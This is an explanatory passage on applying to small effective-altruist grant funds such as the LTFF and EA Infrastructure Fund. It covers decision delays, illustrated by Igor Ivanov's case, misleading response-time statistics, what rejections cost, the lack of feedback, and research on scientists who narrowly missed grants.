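Successful applicants may also wait longer than the overall median. In one set of published figures, the EA Infrastructure Fund's median response time was 27 days, but the median turnaround for grants it had paid out was 57. The second figure may include the time taken to send the money, and the gap may also reflect how quickly managers can refuse a weak application. Someone who expects to succeed is safer planning for 57 days. Unusual grants tend to take even longer because of the legal complications that Parikh described in *Closing the LTFF*, though he understood that EA Funds was working on smoother procedures for them.

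### Igor Ivanov's application

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works mainly with effective altruists, had the best-documented long wait. On 20 October 2023 he applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund for a small grant to treat people who couldn't afford to pay, and gave 24 November as a hard deadline. He paused taking new clients in case the money came, because a therapist can't decently drop existing clients at short notice.

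The deadline passed without an answer. On 5 December Parikh apologised and assured Ivanov of an update within a few days, and on 18 December he wrote that he expected to decide that week. Neither the update nor the decision came on time. On 30 January Parikh told Ivanov that the fund was interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. Ivanov read this as a yes, stopped taking new clients completely, and made promises to other people. In late February he learned that the lawyers were still considering whether the fund could pay for the project at all. He later wrote that the wait had by then hurt his finances and mental health. On 8 March, after 35 emails to three managers, he published his complaint.

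Parikh apologised for poor communication and said he should have been more realistic about timing, but he denied having made firm commitments, distinguishing his aims from promises. Ivanov replied by quoting the two December emails. The first reads like a commitment, as another commenter noted, and the second is a prediction. Parikh also explained that the fund had turned down the original request in January, because it would have struggled to show the public benefit that charity law requires, and was now examining a different version. He hadn't known that Ivanov had stopped taking clients, and regretted not asking.

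Tom Barnes, the manager who assessed the application, also took some of the blame. He had not reached an initial view until 20 November, four days before the deadline. The fund had gone from five part-time managers to Barnes and an acting chair, and he doubted that its total staff time had averaged more than a quarter of one full-time job over the previous three months.

Several commenters blamed Ivanov for acting on an expression of interest. One compared him to a professor who resigns because another university has sounded keen. That criticism is fair as far as the January email goes, but he had first paused new clients in October, when the fund was telling applicants to expect an answer within weeks. A newcomer could hardly have known how little staff time the fund had to meet that estimate. Other applicants in the thread described similar experiences, including a four-month wait for the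 LTFF, so Ivanov's case was not unique. The thread isn't good evidence of how common such waits were, though, because a public complaint attracts other people with complaints.

### Why recent averages look too short

Parikh replied to the thread with figures for all of EA Funds. The median time to a decision was 15 days for people who had applied in the last 30 days, and 20 days for those who had applied in the last 60 or 90. Applicants who filled in a feedback form rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5, though he did not know what proportion of applicants had filled it in.

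These medians can't capture a wait like Ivanov's. Nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than 30 days, so every long wait is either missing from the calculation or counted as shorter than it will turn out to be. Suppose ten people apply on the same day and eventually wait 10, 14, 18, 20, 25, 40, 60, 100, 120 and 150 days. These numbers are invented. The result depends on when the funder does the sum:

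| Days since they applied | People with an answer | Median wait so far | Mean wait so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 of 10 | 18 days | 17.4 days |
| 90 | 7 of 10 | 20 days | 26.7 days |
| 150 | 10 of 10 | 32.5 days | 55.7 days |

The fund works at the same speed in every row. After 90 days, its figures are close to Parikh's median of 20 days and mean of 25, even though three in ten applicants are still waiting. Counting those three as answered on day 90 would raise the mean to 45.7 days, which is still too low. A real 30-day window is more misleading than the first row because it also includes people who applied last week.

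Parikh said his 30-day figure included some undecided applications, and that leaving them out or looking only at them changed the results by no more than 10 days. Ten days is a lot when the median is 20, and none of these calculations can show how long the undecided applications will end up waiting.

The critic who raised the problem proposed that EA Funds look at applications that are at least three months old, then publish the share still unanswered and how long it took until 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent were answered. EA Funds should also say whether the figures include hopeless applications that were rejected immediately. The critic thought an annual update would be enough, and Parikh found the approach reasonable. In the invented example, applicants would learn that half of them could expect an answer within about five weeks, but that a fifth would wait four months or longer. The chance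 of a long wait matters more to someone deciding whether to turn down other work.

Hepburn thought such statistics could make the wait worse. An applicant who knows the median is 30 days, and has heard nothing by day 35, still can't tell whether it would be rude to write. Hepburn would prefer a 90-day promise and an answer on day 85 to a 30-day promise and an answer on day 35. Percentiles help people before they apply, but applicants who are already waiting need a date for their own case. Another commenter suggested that managers tell each applicant when to expect the next message and when to follow up if it doesn't arrive.

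### Planning around an uncertain date

Applicants shouldn't give up income just because a funder has named a decision date. Two hours spent on a form is a small loss, but months without new clients can cost an applicant more than a small grant is worth, and that income is lost even if the application is rejected.

An applicant with existing commitments can avoid much of the problem by proposing to start a set time after the funder confirms the grant, such as three months. A commenter on Ivanov's post noted that academics often start projects six months or more after winning funding, and expected grantmakers to accept similar terms from freelancers. With such terms, Ivanov could have kept taking short-term clients while he waited. Writing the delay into the proposal also removes the pressure some grantees feel to start as soon as they hear.

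Another commenter recommended saving a year's living costs before applying, and asking for enough to cover six months of waiting before or after the grant. For someone who lives on $3,000 a month, those six months add $18,000 to the request, or 43 percent of the LTFF's average grant of about $42,000. The commenter guessed that asking for 30 or 40 percent more would barely reduce the chance of success. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is a risky assumption with a fund as small as TAIF, which started with about $1 million. Saving a year's living costs is good advice for those who can, but many of the people grantmakers most wanted to encourage, such as students and career changers, can't.

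If an applicant's private deadline passes without a decision, it is usually better to take the other job the next day and leave the application open, with a short note to the funder about the change. The applicant can then reconsider if an offer comes. Hepburn would also set a private deadline, but would withdraw the application the day after it passed, to be free of the uncertainty. Until there is a signed agreement, a message that the fund is interested shouldn't change anyone's plans.

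## What a rejection costs and what to do after one

Most people who follow the advice to apply will be rejected. If about one application in five succeeds, as at the Long-Term Future Fund in the eleven months to March 2024, then persuading 100 more people to apply produces about 20 grants and 80 rejections. That assumes the new applicants are as strong as those already applying, and they are probably weaker. According to the fund's *November 2020* (2020), applications tripled from one round to the next while high-quality ones only doubled. The managers guessed that this was mostly due to better outreach, particularly through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

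Suppose the earlier round had 50 applications, 20 of them good. The next round would then have had 150, 40 of them good. Of the 100 extra applications, 20 would have been good, half the earlier rate. If newcomers are also half as likely to get funding, 100 of them would receive 10 grants and 90 rejections.

Even this assumes the fund has more money to give. If its budget is fixed and its grants stay the same size, 100 more applications mean 100 more refusals, some of them for people who would otherwise have got a grant. The fund still benefits because it can choose better projects. Bergal and colleagues count about 615 applications that received no money even in the year to March 2023, when funding was fairly generous.

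Rejected applicants lose little time if they spend only two hours on the form. With nine rejections per grant, that adds up to 18 hours. If each rejected applicant also spends 20 hours on planning, the total is 198 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. A good $42,000 grant may justify that much time, but the rejected applicants get none of the money.

### Costs beyond the time

Rejections from effective altruist employers and funders can hurt more than others. In *When in doubt, apply*, Agarwalla (2022) attributed this to the social and career benefits of these jobs and grants, which make a rejection feel like a judgement from one's own circle. Competition for the most attractive openings is also strong, and some applicants overestimate their chances. Agarwalla had received about 10 rejections from within effective altruism and about 100 from elsewhere, and found that backup plans,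 close friends and working out what had gone wrong helped. Agarwalla also advised limiting the hours spent on each application, partly because long preparation makes a rejection harder to take.

The asterisk in the post's title refers to some caveats. Agarwalla wrote for people who had thought about their options and decided that applying was the right step. Most people, especially newcomers, would probably do better to explore more slowly, for example through a local group or a trial project. Agarwalla also told readers to apply only for jobs they had at least a 25 percent chance of accepting. Three months later, Michael and Akash suggested a threshold of 10 percent.

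A satire of Michael and Akash's post recommends zero applications a year. It jokingly argues that people who never apply can keep thinking of themselves as successful, whereas one rejection probably means that everyone else will reject them too. Few people would defend that inference, but many seem tempted by it, and it leads them to doubt whether they belong in the field when only one proposal was rejected.

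One mid-career job seeker tried to follow the advice to just apply, burnt out halfway through, and switched to volunteering and choosing roles more carefully. Finding a job took five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours. Late-stage rejections helped most, because they showed the job seeker how well the search was going. Small grants usually involve one form and one decision, so a rejected applicant learns much less about their fit for the work. Competition makes a rejection even less informative. One LTFF manager often saw extremely talented people fail to get doctoral places in AI that they would surely have got a few years earlier.

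A rejection can also hurt an applicant's chances with the next funder. In one anonymised case, an LTFF manager noticed that another grantmaker had rejected the same applicant, asked why, and heard of serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence. Those doubts hurt the applicant, and the earlier rejection mattered because it led the manager to ask. For most people, the larger risk to their reputation comes from winning a grant and then producing mediocre results. The same manager thought such results were perhaps the most common reason on a list of hidden reasons for rejection.

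Rejected applicants also influence other people, and Jonas Vollmer complained about the vocal ones for this reason. He thought rejections were usually about the particular project and person. A year later, an LTFF manager supported this view, saying that most rejected applications within the fund's scope failed because the managers doubted the applicant was a good fit for the project.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a refusal on such grounds might mean that a capable person chose the wrong project, that a good project needs someone else, or that the managers would hesitate to fund this person for anything. When funding is short, it might only mean that the money ran out. Applicants who get no reasons can't tell which applies, so they can hardly apply Vollmer's reasoning. After several unexplained refusals, someone who tells friends that funding is hard to get is accurately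 describing their experience.

### Why refusals come without reasons

In *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, an applicant describes going to the EA Infrastructure Fund's office hours at a London conference in 2022 to learn more about their application, and getting a polite but not very helpful response. Many others there had similar complaints. Another applicant had spent about 50 hours on proposals for a venture meant to raise money for effective altruist causes, and had received about four refusals without feedback. They accepted the grantmakers' reasons for not giving any, but still found a refusal harder to accept without an explanation. They planned to apply again, and said a minute of explanation might have led them to improve the next proposal or drop it, which would have saved the grantmakers time as well.

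Linchuan Zhang, then a new part-time LTFF manager, argued in 2022 that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. Quick remarks seldom improve someone's plans, and may do harm if the person takes them too seriously because they come from a funder. Changing a plan properly can take several conversations, and even then a rejected proposal rarely becomes one of the fund's best. The same hours could go towards finding better projects. A manager at one fund wrote fairly elaborate comments for an applicant, but colleagues advised against sending them, and the manager later thought the colleagues were probably right.

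That is a good case against long feedback, but a weaker one against a single line. Several readers proposed the latter, as a box to tick for "too confusing" or "risk of harm", or a standard list of ten common reasons. One grantmaker replied that such lines are quick to write but can make applicants very angry, so it takes time to word them carefully. That is reasonable, but a fund that gives no feedback for this reason is protecting itself by not telling applicants why it rejected them.

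*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests a compromise in which AI safety funders score every application on the reasons it did well or badly and publish statistics from the scores. Applicants would learn which weaknesses are common and could check their own proposals for them. Managers wouldn't have to write criticism of individual applications, but applicants wouldn't learn which weakness led to their own rejection.

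Derrick, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted, actionable and fair*, interviewed 19 early-career researchers turned down by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and analysed 81 reviewers' comments. Applicants said comments encouraged them to try again if they identified a specific problem, asked for something feasible within 6 to 12 months, and judged the work by standards suited to an early career. Vague or unfair comments pushed people towards giving up. The study is small and relies on people's memories of their own motives, but it suggests that a funder that can't write good comments may do less harm by writing none.

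In April 2022 Michael Aird slightly revised his earlier advice in a comment on *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* (2021). He had expected fund managers to ask questions if a promising application was unclear. Now he thought it "unfortunately plausible" that they would quickly reject an application that didn't explain its scope, its steps or how it would do good, without giving feedback. Often they would have little to say except that they didn't expect the project to do much good. He still called the application the start of a dialogue, but said the dialogue might involve other advisers, or applicants might have to guess what the funder thought.

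### What fell just below the bar

The LTFF's November 2023 list of applications it had narrowly turned down gives applicants something to compare themselves with. It contains ten fictionalised requests, each based on one to three real ones from about the previous three months, for $467,000 in total. Among them were:

- $7,000 for a recent Cambridge master's graduate to spend four months on how AI models learn social norms
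- $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, so that a British specialist in AI ethics with informal job offers from the US government could get a green card
- $25,000 for a former academic with several papers in prominent journals to study Australia's resilience to a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere
- $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to move into AI safety

None of these applicants looks unsuited to the field. The managers called the ten the most promising applications they had turned down for lack of money, so the average rejected proposal was weaker. One manager said in the comments that grants just above the bar looked much the same, with no sharp drop in quality below it. Because the bar soon fell again, some of these applicants could have succeeded with the same proposal a few months later.

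Asking for less would not always have helped. The LTFF fairly regularly offered smaller sums to bring a project above the funding bar, but a 20 percent cut often made the grant unattractive compared with the applicant's other options. A later list, *The grant decision boundary*, was less helpful to readers because it mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections, and one reader complained that it was impossible to tell which were which.

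### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Academic funders keep applicants' scores, so researchers can compare people who barely won a grant with people who barely missed one. The two groups should be nearly identical close to the cut-off, and later differences between them are probably due to the decision itself.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. Of the narrow losers, 40 percent later applied for the next grant up, the mid-career Vidi, and 10 percent won one. Of the narrow winners, 59 percent applied and 26 percent won. Over eight years the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in grants than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni itself. They had no measurable advantage in publications or citations, and most of the losers who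 stopped applying had not left academia or moved abroad.

By a rough calculation, between a third and a half of the 16-point gap in winning a Vidi came from near-losers not applying again, provided that those who stayed away had prospects similar to those who applied. About 25 percent of the near-losers who applied again succeeded, against 44 percent of the narrow winners who applied. If the near-losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a Vidi, closing 5 points of the gap. At the winners' success rate, the difference in applying accounts for about 8 points. Bol and colleagues suggested telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, at no cost to the funder.

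Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found a more encouraging pattern among junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health for grants averaging $1.3 million. They compared 623 applicants who narrowly missed funding with 561 who narrowly won it. A near miss added about a 12.6 percent chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's system over the next ten years. But the near-miss applicants who remained did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the most cited 5 percent in their field, compared with 13.3 percent for the winners.

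Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because the weaker scientists among them had left. They removed narrow winners who had many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near misses still did better. They concluded that failure itself had probably taught or motivated those who persisted. But they warned against deliberately putting obstacles in young scientists' way, and could not say whether the finding held for applicants who scored far from the cut-off.

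That conclusion now looks doubtful. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated both analyses on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. It again found that unfunded people applied less often. An average applicant had a 29 percent chance of applying again within five years of a rejection, compared with 36 percent after a success. But the benefit of failure was not consistent across funders, and one reviewer noted that it seemed to come from a single Austrian funder. The paper's explanation is that rejected scientists are especially likely to reapply if their work is already well cited, which makes it look as if those who return have improved.

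More recent British data also suggest that a rejection reduces researchers' later funding more than the quality of their work. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who reached the final stage of applying for Medical Research Council funding. The 408 winners later raised more research income than the others, but overall they published no more and were cited no more. However, women who won were cited more than women who didn't.

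Unlike someone asking the LTFF for $40,000, these scientists had doctorates, usually had an employer, and were competing for several years of funding. A person who wants a grant to live on may have to take an unrelated job after a refusal, so the practical damage could be greater even though the sum is smaller. Small funders also don't tell applicants how close they came. The finding most likely to apply to small grants is that some people with decent prospects stop applying after one refusal, so nobody should tell a rejected applicant that the experience will make them stronger.

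### Choosing what to do next

One refusal should lower an applicant's expectations, but not by much. Suppose a third of applicants have strong proposals with a 50 percent chance of funding, and the rest have weak ones with a 5 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which kind they have starts with a 20 percent chance. If funders judge each application afresh, that chance falls to 14 percent after one refusal, 10 percent after two and 8 percent after three.

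With the invented figures used earlier for a grant worth $5,000 to the applicant, filling in another two-hour form is still clearly worthwhile after three refusals. Spending 20 more hours planning a new project just to apply again is worthwhile only with at least a 17.6 percent chance of success, and the chance is already below that after one refusal. Unless the fund has more money than before, sending the same text to the same manager has a lower chance than these figures assume, because the manager has already judged it.

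It makes sense to ask the funder for reasons if the answer would change what the applicant does next. A short question, such as whether the problem was the project, the applicant's experience or the budget, is easier to answer than a request for comments. One reader thought the LTFF's rejection email ruled out feedback, then learned from a comment that the fund did offer it once to people who asked. Applicants should write to a grantmaker before approaching them at a conference. One grantmaker was happy to meet someone who had written first, while another didn't want disappointed applicants to ambush them.

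If no answer comes, Aird recommended asking people who know the subject and are less busy than grantmakers. Michelle Hutchinson, replying to Vollmer, suggested posting a one-page summary of the problem, the proposed solution and the team, which might also attract another funder. Posting publicly takes some courage. When the applicant with four refusals mentioned them in public, a stranger bluntly criticised the venture's posted pitch for showing no relevant experience. The applicant thanked the stranger and explained that the full proposal covered it, so they at least learned what the short version lacked.

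Reapplying after a rejection doesn't seem to hurt an applicant's chances. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, a reader asked whether a rejected applicant who came back with more evidence would do worse than a newcomer with the identical proposal. A manager answered that the returning applicant would definitely be at least as likely to get the money. New evidence, a clearer plan or a lower funding bar are good reasons to try the same fund again. A different funder is the better choice if the project was outside the first fund's scope, or if that fund's managers simply weren't convinced.

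The mid-career job seeker's rule was to change course or give up after about 100 hours without progress or an encouraging sign. The number will vary with a person's savings and other commitments. Before continuing, the job seeker would ask whether any application had gone well and whether another 100 to 200 hours would noticeably improve the odds. If the answer was clearly no, they would rethink their approach or spend time building skills.
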